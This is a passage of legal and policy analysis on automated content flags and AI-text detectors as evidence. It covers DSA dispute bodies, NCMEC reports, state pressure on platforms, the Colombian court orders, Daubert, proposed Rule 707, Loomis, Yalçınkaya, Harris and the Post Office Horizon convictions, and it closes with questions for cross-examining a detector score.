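| Dangerous organisations and individuals | 36 | 61% |
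| Violence and crime | 20 | 60% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 229 | 48% |
| Hate speech | 77 | 45% |

The top row is closest to what a government looks for when it searches for support of terrorism, but it has only 36 cases, so the true overturn rate for such disputes could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

The centre overturned 55% of the 341 Facebook removals it reviewed, while Meta says that more than 90% of Facebook's removals are right. Both figures can be true, because the centre saw only removals that a user had disputed and for which Meta had supplied the post. People with a good case are more likely to persist, which would raise the overturn rate. A platform might also be quicker to hand over posts when it expects to win, which would lower the rate.

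Users whose accounts are suspended fare worst. By March 2026 they had sent the centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions. Over 5,000 were within its scope, but platforms had supplied the content in fewer than 150 cases. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. The remaining users got a default decision that the platform could ignore.

Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and overturned 74% of the platform decisions it could review, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Between April and September, fraud and scams drew more eligible disputes than any other subject, and in the earlier report the centre had overturned 80% of decisions to leave suspected scams online. More such cases would raise the average even if platforms had not got worse. Google supplied two pieces of content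 after more than 850 requests.

A decision in the user's favour may also have no effect. In December 2025, a photographer in Czechia disputed Facebook's removal of a nude that complied with the rules, and got the picture back in March. But after more than 1,000 decisions in cases about hateful posts brought by three campaign groups, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published for the European Commission in November 2026, concluded that the system works but depends on better cooperation. It lists disagreements over which cases qualify, access to case information, what platforms tell users, fees, and whether platforms carry out decisions.

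Platforms now pay for every dispute that goes to an outside settlement body, whether their decision was right or wrong, which may weaken their incentive to make fewer mistakes. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards settlement bodies for quantity rather than quality. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested the idea behind such bodies in a laboratory experiment, published in 2022, in which participants acted as platforms and creators. Without an outside body, platforms removed too much and creators rarely complained. Outside review that charged platforms for their mistakes reduced wrongful removals.

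### Who appeals, and what an explanation changes

Organised groups appeal far more than their numbers would suggest. Three of them, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, supplied roughly a third of the cases in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content itself. This is probably why Slovakia and Belgium are among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per head. Being well known also helps. In October 2026 Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, and Meta apologised after the suspension made headlines. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes other organisations and individuals, many of them queer or progressive, that lost accounts without a clear reason, and most of them can't count on press coverage.

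Many people don't appeal because they don't know what they did. In a 2019 study, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 people whose posts Reddit moderators had removed. Thirty-seven percent did not understand why, and only 18% thought the removal was appropriate. People who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair. In a survey that Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* describes, nearly half of respondents said they hadn't known the rule they had broken.

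An explanation can also prevent later violations. In a second 2019 study, Jhaver and colleagues analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who got a reason for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots. Moderators chose when to explain, so the users who got a reason may have differed from those who didn't. J. Nathan Matias avoided that problem with a randomised experiment on a Reddit science forum. Displaying the rules at the top of a discussion raised the chance that a newcomer would follow them by about eight percentage points, and it also increased the number of newcomers who took part.

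The right to appeal doesn't by itself make people feel fairly treated. In a 2020 study, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues showed participants a Facebook suspension with several appeal designs, and none made the process seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal at all. So an agency shouldn't judge its appeals process by how satisfied people are. It also shouldn't judge it by how few people appeal, because a foreign student whose post a government has flagged has far more reason to stay quiet than an Instagram user does.

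### Reports from platforms to the police

American law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes reports to police around the world. The law doesn't require platforms to search for this material, but the large ones do. Most detections come from comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, and some come from classifiers that look for new ones. Meta says its platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025.

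Some national police forces have said how many of the reports concern a crime. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found that 99,375 of them, or 48%, had no criminal relevance under German law. The Swiss federal police have put that share at around 80% for Switzerland. Irish police told the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that they had received 4,192 referrals in 2020, of which they confirmed 852, or 20%, as abuse material and classed 471, or 11%, as false positives.

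These shares are hard to compare. In Ireland, most referrals fell into neither group, so the share of failures could be 11% or 80%, depending on how one counts the rest. A report may also lack criminal relevance because the law differs between countries or because it contains too little information to act on, and in those cases the detector made no mistake. Still, the German total includes more than 106,000 reports that did concern a possible crime against a child, and the BKA considers them an important source of leads.

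In 2021, a nurse asked a San Francisco father, whom The New York Times identified only as Mark, for photographs of his small son's swollen genitals before a video consultation. Google's software flagged a picture from his phone, and Google closed his account and reported him. Police obtained warrants for everything in the account, and the investigator concluded that there had been no crime. The investigator had tried to contact Mark, but Google had provided his phone number and email address and had shut both off. Mark sent Google the police report that cleared him, but the company still refused to restore his account.

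American appeals courts disagree about what police may do with an automated flag that no person has checked. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and an officer opened them without a warrant, though nobody at Google had viewed them. The Ninth Circuit held that this was an unlawful search because the officer learned more by viewing the images than he knew from the match. A year earlier, the Sixth Circuit had ruled the other way on similar facts, reasoning that a match between digital fingerprints is almost certain to be correct. That argument would be much weaker for a classifier that judges new images, because classifiers have a higher false positive rate.

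The EU's DSA requires hosting companies to tell the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The speaker may hear of an investigation late or not at all. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 81,064 requests for user data from US authorities, and 77.3% came with an order not to tell the user.

### Removal orders and informal requests

Governments also search for content themselves, as Germany's media regulators do with KIVI. To get a post removed, they can issue an order or report it to the platform like any other user.

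Under the DSA, a government order to remove content should cite the law, explain why the content is illegal and say how to challenge the order, and the platform must pass this information to the user. The EU's separate regulation on terrorist content gives a platform one hour to obey but allows a challenge in court. Authorities in six countries had issued at least 349 orders under that regulation by the end of 2023, according to the Commission. The numbers can be far larger elsewhere. Meta restricted more than 27 million items under local laws in the second half of 2025, down from 35 million in the first half, a decline it attributes to fewer automatic blocks in Indonesia.

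A report to the platform leaves much less of a record. The company compares the post with its own rules, and if it removes the post, the decision is formally its own. The company has to mention in its statement of reasons that someone reported the post, but it names the reporter only where strictly necessary, so the user may never find out that it was a police unit. Police involvement is also hard to see in the statistics. According to the European Commission, platforms took 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn and Pinterest record only the rule violation when a post breaks both the law and their rules.

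### When a platform's removal counts as the state's

Under American constitutional law, the question is whether officials coerced the platform. The principle goes back to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and had police officers visit to ask what they had done about the books. The distributors withdrew them. The Supreme Court treated this as state censorship, although the commission had no power to ban books, and noted that publishers got neither notice nor a hearing.

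*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade a company to drop it, but they may not use threats to make the company suppress it. Courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. But in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

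Under this rule, responsibility for removing flagged posts depends on how the agency makes its request. If an agency sends a platform links to the 1,890 posts from the earlier worked example, 990 of them harmless, and invites it to check them against its own rules, the removals are probably the platform's. If the message comes from an official who can fine the platform and says she expects results by Friday, a court could treat every removal as the state's. The agency would then have suppressed 990 harmless posts without bringing any of the 1,890 before a judge, which *Freedman* exists to prevent.

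*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, shows how hard it is to prove that government pressure caused a platform to remove a post. Two states and five social media users said that the White House, health authorities and the FBI had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The lower courts found coercion. The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs by six votes to three without deciding that question, because they had not shown standing to seek an order against future pressure. Each had to show that a particular official was linked to a particular platform's restriction of their own speech, and that this was likely to happen again. Platforms had begun removing such posts before much of the contact with officials, and they often refused requests. An FBI agent testified that platforms acted on about half of the election posts the bureau reported.

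To show that an official caused a removal, a speaker needs the official's message, the platform's response and the dates of both, and usually has none of them. The case of ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, is unusual because an official made the demand public. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had demanded that Apple remove the app, and Apple removed it the same day. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, sued in December. A user whose post disappears after an unpublished email from an agency can't plead such a connection.

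## Detector output and other algorithmic evidence in court

In most disputes over a flag, an official or a company runs the detector and a judge looks at the result afterwards. In 2026, the criminal chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court itself ran a lawyer's appeal through Winston AI, a commercial detector, and rejected the appeal in order AP760-2026. A lawyer then ran the order through a detector and got a score of 93%.

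That score doesn't show that the judges used AI. It may be a false positive, and nobody outside the court knows how they drafted the order. But a score alone is no better evidence against a lawyer than against a judge. Running the detector on the chamber's orders from before ChatGPT would show how often it wrongly flags Colombian legal prose.

### What else the Colombian court could rely on

A brief for cassation, the extraordinary appeal to Colombia's Supreme Court, must identify a recognised kind of legal error and argue it clearly and precisely. The court can refuse a brief that does not, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

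The same chamber returned to the subject on 20 March 2026 in order AP1902-2026, which rejected the appeal of a man convicted of sexually abusing a child. The court's digest of its rulings (Corte Suprema de Justicia, 2026) describes AP760-2026 as a similar case, in which the court had used technological checks to help determine a brief's origin. By that account, the software helped the judges decide who wrote the brief, which is a separate question from whether the brief was good enough.

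In the March case the judges didn't need a detector, because the lawyer had declared using AI. The brief repeated the same criticisms under different headings, alleged errors that Colombian law doesn't recognise, and never named the defendant, the victim or any witness. Anyone can check these defects by reading the brief, and it would have failed because of them even if a person had written every word. A detector could only have helped explain how the defects arose.

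The judges also did not decide how reliable detectors are. They mentioned the criticism that these programs react to verbatim quotes from earlier rulings, to certain words and to excellent drafting. Good legal briefs have all three, so the criticism is a strong reason for a court to test a detector on old briefs before relying on it.

Colombia already had rules relevant to the judges' conduct in AP760-2026. Under the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323/24* (2024), courts that use AI tools must clearly disclose the results and where they used them, so that the parties can contest them. By that standard, the chamber should have shown the lawyer the score and invited a reply before ruling. In December 2024, the council governing the judiciary also adopted an agreement that restricts judges' use of AI to assess evidence and examine facts. Who wrote a brief is a question of fact, so a court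 that uses a detector to settle it comes close to what the agreement restricts.

The court's civil chamber handled a similar suspicion better in February. The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AC739-2026* (2026) concerns a lawyer who had cited rulings that don't exist. The court first asked the lawyer for an explanation. The lawyer then submitted a corrected filing with new cases, which it said could be verified in the court's own records, but those weren't authentic either. According to El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema toma decisión histórica*, the court rejected the appeal and fined the lawyer 15 times the monthly minimum wage. The court didn't have to estimate the probability that AI was involved, because a lawyer who invents precedents is at fault either way. The fine also fell on the person responsible, whereas rejecting a brief in a criminal appeal mostly harms the convicted client, who may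 not know how the lawyer wrote it.

### The Daubert questions

In American federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's testimony. In the leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider several factors, none of them decisive on its own: whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, how often it errs, whether other specialists have reviewed it, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

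Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence builds on that decision. The expert's testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

Text detectors are easy to test, and independent researchers have tested the main commercial ones. But the audits described earlier covered novels, news articles, reviews, admissions essays and research abstracts, so they provide little evidence of how well detectors work on legal briefs or forty-word posts. An expert who relied on them in a dispute over an appeal would be open to challenge under the last part of Rule 702, which concerns the application of the method to the facts.

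Published error rates may not hold for legal filings, but courts can measure their own by testing detectors on filings that predate ChatGPT. If the exact version a court uses flagged none of 3,000 appeals from before December 2022, the rule of three would put its false positive rate on such appeals below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A clerk could run this test in about a week, and the result would be far better evidence than the figures on the vendor's website.

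Peer review is patchier. Journals and conferences have published some studies of detectors, others are preprints, and the companies disclose little about how their products work. This secrecy makes the method harder to review than the error rate, because an outsider can measure how often a program flags old human writing without knowing how it works.

Detectors do worst on standards for their operation. No recognised protocol sets the minimum length of a text, what to remove from the file before testing or the threshold to use, and vendors disagree on what their percentages mean. By contrast, American states approve particular breath-testing machines, require regular calibration and certify the officers who use them.

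Acceptance of AI detectors is divided, with some universities relying on them and others having switched them off. Turnitin and GPTZero advise against acting on a score alone, and opposing counsel could use that advice to challenge a witness who did.

A judge could reasonably admit a well-tested commercial detector's result on a long text, of a kind the detector had been tested on, as evidence that a machine probably produced the wording. The judge should exclude a chatbot's opinion that an essay "looks AI-generated", because GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged nearly half of a set of old abstracts when asked for such opinions.

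How the witness states the result also matters. Forensic scientists who compare DNA often report only a likelihood ratio and leave the jury to combine it with the other evidence. An expert on detectors could likewise testify that a flag is 90 times as likely on a machine-written text as on a human-written one. An expert who instead testifies that there is a 98% chance the defendant used AI has assumed a base rate, which the detector did not measure.

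### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 regulates expert witnesses, so a party can try to avoid it by not calling one. A police officer can paste a message into a classifier and print the result without any expertise or knowledge of how the program works. If the officer simply presents the printout, it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies.

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, describes how the proposal has developed. The original version, released for public comment in August 2025, would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same evidence would be expert testimony coming from a person.

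A few commentators thought it was too early for a rule because there was no problem yet to solve. Many others disagreed, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which said that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some wanted a notice requirement, and some wanted separate requirements that didn't depend on Rule 702, although AI evidence would then face different rules depending on whether an expert testified.

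Commentators also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit AI output without an expert to explain it. Some wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought this too strict because other evidence, such as unbiased validation tests, could also show that a program is reliable. Such tests are essential for detectors, since an error rate measured on old human texts is more informative than an engineer's confidence in the detector, but someone still has to explain to the court whether the test conditions resemble those of the case.

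On 7 May 2026 the committee settled on a compromise draft. It applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines, and its definition easily covers a detector. The side offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances the court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. The other side would get reasonable notice before trial.

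A draft note to the rule lists what judges should look at, and most of it translates directly into questions about a detector:

| The draft note asks about | For a detector, this means |
|---|---|
| Training data that represent the population in the case | Whether the human examples included people who write like the speaker |
| Validation in circumstances similar to the case | A test on texts of the same kind, length and language |
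| Records, and whether anyone can reproduce the output | A saved copy of the input and access to the same version |
| Evaluation by people independent of the developer | Audits that the vendor did not run or pay for |
| The opponent's access to the system, for example by a research licence | A chance to run it on the speaker's older writing |
| Information on how and why the process works | What the score means and what tends to raise it |

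The note also covers programs that nobody can explain, which include most trained detectors. Judges should usually find these unreliable unless the party offering the evidence has an expert describe the training and produces validation studies that show a low error rate. Under this approach, a good detector is admissible even if nobody can say why it flagged a particular paragraph. That is defensible as a rule about reliability, but it leaves the speaker little to challenge except the error rate.

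The committee decided not to publish the new draft. At the suggestion of Judge James Dever, who chairs the body above it, the committee planned to have technologists and legal specialists examine the draft at its autumn meeting, partly to help decide whether any rule is needed. Furman reported this to Dever's committee for its meeting on 3 and 4 June. The revised text would need a new round of public comment. If that began in August 2027, the rule would normally take effect in December 2029, so detector evidence will reach juries under the existing rules for at least the next three years.

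### When a detector challenges genuine evidence

The same committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes but is keeping it in reserve because it thinks no amendment is needed yet. Only 15 judges in a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, said they had dealt with deepfake issues. Courts normally admit a recording if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Under the draft, a party who claims that AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a jury to find fabrication. The side offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

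Suppose a protester sues over an arrest and offers a phone recording of the officer's words, and the officer's lawyer offers an audio detector's flag as evidence that the recording is fake. On the Podonos clips, Hive's product flagged 69.5% of fakes and 2.4% of real speech, a likelihood ratio of about 29. If one in a hundred recordings offered in such cases is fake, the flag raises the probability of fabrication to about 23%. A jury could not reasonably find fabrication on the flag alone, so the judge should not start an inquiry. If the detector performs worse on phone recordings than on clean clips, the flag is even weaker evidence.

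A judge who treats any flag as sufficient would make the protester prove that a genuine recording is authentic, which may be hard if the phone is lost or the file has passed through a messaging app. Under the draft note, testimony from a witness who knows the recording will not ordinarily be enough at this stage. A wrong flag could therefore keep genuine evidence of official misconduct from a jury.

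### Where the rules of evidence don't apply

Most state measures against speakers never come before a jury. Except for the rules on privilege, such as attorney-client privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to issuing search or arrest warrants, grand jury proceedings, bail hearings or sentencing. Immigration judges admit evidence if it is relevant and its use is fundamentally fair, a much looser test than the federal rules. Universities and grant agencies set their own rules within the limits of due process.

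So Rule 707 would not help a student whose visa is revoked. But constitutional and human rights law also sets some limits outside trials, and courts have worked these out in cases about other kinds of algorithms.

### Risk scores and teachers' scores

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors linked the car to a drive-by shooting, but Loomis denied taking part. At sentencing the judge referred to COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates from an interview and criminal records how likely a person is to reoffend. The program rated Loomis high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated its scoring method as a trade secret.

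In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had considered the defendant's COMPAS risk score. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, though not how they were weighted. It also accepted that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without COMPAS. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required a written warning with every report that includes a score. The warning must say, among other things, that the formula is secret, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

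The court in Loomis held that the risk score could not be the deciding factor in a sentence. This protection depends on judges accurately remembering their own reasoning, since it is hard to show that a judge who saw "high risk" would have chosen the same sentence without it. The court was also reassured that defendants could check the score's inputs. That reassurance does not apply to detectors, because a writer can confirm only that the detector analyzed the right essay, and the accuracy of that input was never in dispute.

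The Houston teachers had a stronger case. Their school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and aimed to dismiss teachers with persistently low scores. The company would not reveal the program, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even with some access. In 2017 Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss their procedural due process claim, reasoning that anything from a typing error to a fault in the code could make a score wrong and that the teachers had no meaningful way to find out. The district had resisted correcting known mistakes because recalculating one teacher's score could change others'.

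Smith did not order the company to disclose its secrets. He suggested that a public body that can't let people verify a score may keep the secret, but must then stop firing people because of the score. The parties settled that year, and the district agreed not to use unverifiable scores to end a teacher's employment.

This solution suits detectors well because it leaves the choice to the agency, which could keep a detector secret and use it to choose what to read, but would then have to prove its case by other means. Smith rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were too crude to be constitutional. Governments may use crude tools as long as the people affected can check the results. The teachers also had jobs protected by law, which gave them a property interest that rejected grant applicants and visa holders usually lack.

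### Access to source code

Secrecy matters more in criminal trials. When a DNA sample contains material from several people, laboratories use software to calculate how strongly it points to a suspect. Defence lawyers have asked to read the code, and courts have disagreed about whether to let them. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court refused to order the maker of TrueAllele, one of the leading programs, to disclose its code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court let a murder defendant's experts examine the same program's code under a protective order, so that they could challenge the claim that scientists generally accept the program. The code had about 170,000 lines, and by one estimate a reviewer working under the company's original conditions would have needed more than eight years to review them.

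Code reviews have found problems in forensic software. In 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered New York City's laboratory to disclose the code of its own DNA program to a defendant, whose expert found an undocumented step that dropped some of the data from the calculation. In *State v. Chun* (2008), outside firms reviewed the code of a breath-test machine used by New Jersey police and found an error that could distort results when a driver had to give a third breath sample. New Jersey's Supreme Court found the machine reliable overall but ordered a correction.

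In *State v. Underdahl* (2009), the Minnesota Supreme Court required two drivers to explain why they needed the code of the machine that had tested their breath. One got access because he showed, with supporting material, how faults in the code could affect the result. The court refused the other, who had offered nothing specific.

Source code reveals less about a modern text detector than about the DNA and breath-test programs, which follow steps that a programmer wrote down, so a reader can find a wrong step. A trained detector may run on a few hundred lines of ordinary code, but its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers learned from examples. An expert can read all of them without learning why the program flagged an essay. The expert needs the same version of the model and permission to run thousands of texts through it, which many vendors' terms of use may forbid. A defendant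 who asks a judge for that access and shows a reason to doubt the detector, such as its flagging an essay she wrote in 2019, has a better argument than the driver who gave no reason.

### Yalçınkaya and the app that counted as proof

Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a Turkish schoolteacher, was one of many thousands of people prosecuted after the attempted coup of 2016 as members of the movement that the government blames for it. The decisive evidence against him was his alleged use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkish courts treated use of the app as enough by itself to prove membership of an armed terrorist organisation. He was sentenced to more than six years in prison.

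In Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye (September 2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found three violations of the European Convention. Turkish law required proof that a member of an armed terrorist organisation knew its aims and intended to take part in it. The Turkish courts inferred all of this automatically from Yalçınkaya's use of the messaging app ByLock, and so in effect created an offence that Parliament had not enacted. They also denied him a fair trial, because he never saw the raw data behind the claim, nobody responded properly to his request for an independent examination, and the courts did not address his arguments about the data's reliability. They violated his freedom of association by treating his membership of a lawful trade union and association as corroboration.

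In December 2017 Turkish prosecutors announced that more than 11,000 phone numbers had been wrongly linked to ByLock because other apps had silently redirected the phones to its servers. Some people had spent months in prison because of these errors. Innocent users could not have discovered the redirection themselves, because only the state held the records that showed it.

The judgment gives speakers in Europe two arguments against a flag. The first is that the flag may be unreliable, so the court must let the defence test the data and must answer its objections. The second applies even to a perfect detector. If an offence requires intent, as support for terrorism usually does, a judge can't treat a flag as proof of intent. The US Supreme Court reached a similar position on threats in *Counterman*, by different reasoning. The union membership in the Turkish case also shows why courts should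 be careful about what they accept as corroboration. A person's lawful associations and opinions may fit the accusation, but they also fit many innocent people.

### Drug dogs and grounds for a search

A flag that proves little may still justify further investigation. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), an officer stopped Clayton Harris for an expired number plate and noticed that he was nervous and had an open beer can. The officer's dog, Aldo, signalled drugs at the door handle of Harris's truck. The search found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but it did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was on bail, the same officer stopped him again and Aldo signalled again, but the truck contained nothing of interest.

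Florida's Supreme Court held that police who rely on a drug-detection dog's alert to justify a search must produce the dog's field record, including its false alerts. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Probable cause for such a search requires only a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime, judged on all the circumstances. A court can presume that the alert is enough if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after testing it in controlled conditions, or if the dog has recently completed a training programme that evaluated how well it finds drugs. The defendant may challenge the training, the test and the dog's record. The Court thought field records less informative than controlled tests, because a dog that alerts to a car with no drugs in it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier.

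Courts refuse to put a number on probable cause. If it means a one-in-three chance, a flag from the detector in the earlier example, with its likelihood ratio of 90, is enough when about one item in 180 is a real threat. For a flag to be 95% likely to be right, about one item in six would have to be a real threat. So if the analogy with dogs holds, police could search based on flags that fall far short of proof.

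The analogy partly holds. In *New York v. P.J. Video* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a warrant to seize films needs the same probable cause as any other warrant. In a case about a police search of Stanford's student newspaper, it also said that warrants must describe what police are looking for with particular care when the material may be protected speech. An officer with a flagged threat, a named victim and an earlier complaint probably could, and should, get a warrant for the sender's phone.

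A drug dog's alert leads to a search that usually settles the matter in fifteen minutes. But after a detector flags a student's post as support for terrorism, police may copy the student's messages, contacts and drafts and still not know what the post meant. The search itself does much of the damage, because other students will hear of it and say less. Judges have also tolerated dogs because a sniff reveals only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. A classifier scans everything, and nearly all of it is lawful. A provenance detector usually isn't looking for anything like contraband, because writing with AI is not a crime.

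The presumption in *Harris* also requires evidence that the dog did well in a test. A police force that had measured its classifier's error rates on similar posts might claim the same presumption, but an officer who has only the vendor's accuracy figure has a much weaker case. Even certified dogs can do badly on the road. In three years of suburban traffic stops that the *Chicago Tribune* examined in 2011, officers found drugs or drug equipment after 44% of alerts, and after only 27% when the driver was Hispanic. Handlers may have unconsciously cued the dogs. A detector can't respond to such cues, but the officer still chooses whose posts to scan.

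### The British presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors in criminal cases had to prove that the computer was working correctly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, argued that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from faulty data entry.

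The Post Office cases showed how wrong the presumption that computers work properly could be. From 1999 the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, built by ICL, later part of Fujitsu, which sometimes reported that money was missing from a branch when it wasn't. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches. Seema Misra asked repeatedly before her trial for more records of Horizon's faults and didn't get them. To rebut the presumption she needed evidence that the system could fail, and the Post Office, which was prosecuting her, controlled access to that evidence. In 2010 she went to prison while pregnant. Many others believed they were the only ones with unexplained losses.

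In 2019 a civil judge found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption and which kinds of software a new rule should cover. One option is to require the prosecution to show that its software is reliable, as it had to before 2000, but to exempt routine material such as text messages.

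The presumption has an extra defect when applied to detectors. It concerns malfunction, but a detector can wrongly flag an honest essay while working as designed, and its makers know this will sometimes happen. The Law Commission's reason for the presumption also fails, because a wrong flag looks the same as a right one. A British court should therefore accept, at most, that the program ran properly and produced the score, and require separate proof of how often such scores are misleading. The Post Office's silence about other branches also suggests requesting, in every case, the vendor's and the agency's records of flags that turned out to be wrong.

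### Questions for cross-examining a detector score

An official who tested the detector properly can answer most of the following questions in a few minutes, and the score will then be fair evidence of whatever the detector measures. The speaker's lawyer should try to learn the answers before the hearing, because a good answer strengthens the government's case.

- What exactly did you put into the program, and can you put the same file in again now? A header, a quotation or an update by the vendor may change the result.
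- What does the percentage mean? A witness who calls "93%" the chance that the speaker used AI should have to say where the base rate came from.
- What score would have led you to drop the matter, and did you choose that limit before you saw this one?
- How many innocent texts of this kind and length have you run through this version, and how many did it flag? If the witness cites the vendor's figure, the next question is which texts the vendor used.
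- How many of those texts came from people who write as this speaker does, in the same dialect or as a second language?
- How did you come to scan this item, and how many others did you scan? The answer separates a check on a suspect from a search of everyone.
- Did you try any other detector, or run this one more than once, and where are all the results?
- Would the program also flag a text that a person wrote and then polished with a permitted tool?
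- Which records do you have of flags that you or the vendor later withdrew?
- Will you let the speaker's expert run the same version on the speaker's older writing?
- Had you seen the score when you judged the style, the sources or the speaker's explanation? If so, those judgements may only repeat it.
- Which part of the rule does the score help to prove, and what evidence do you have for each of the others?
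- If the judge excluded the score, would you still bring this case?
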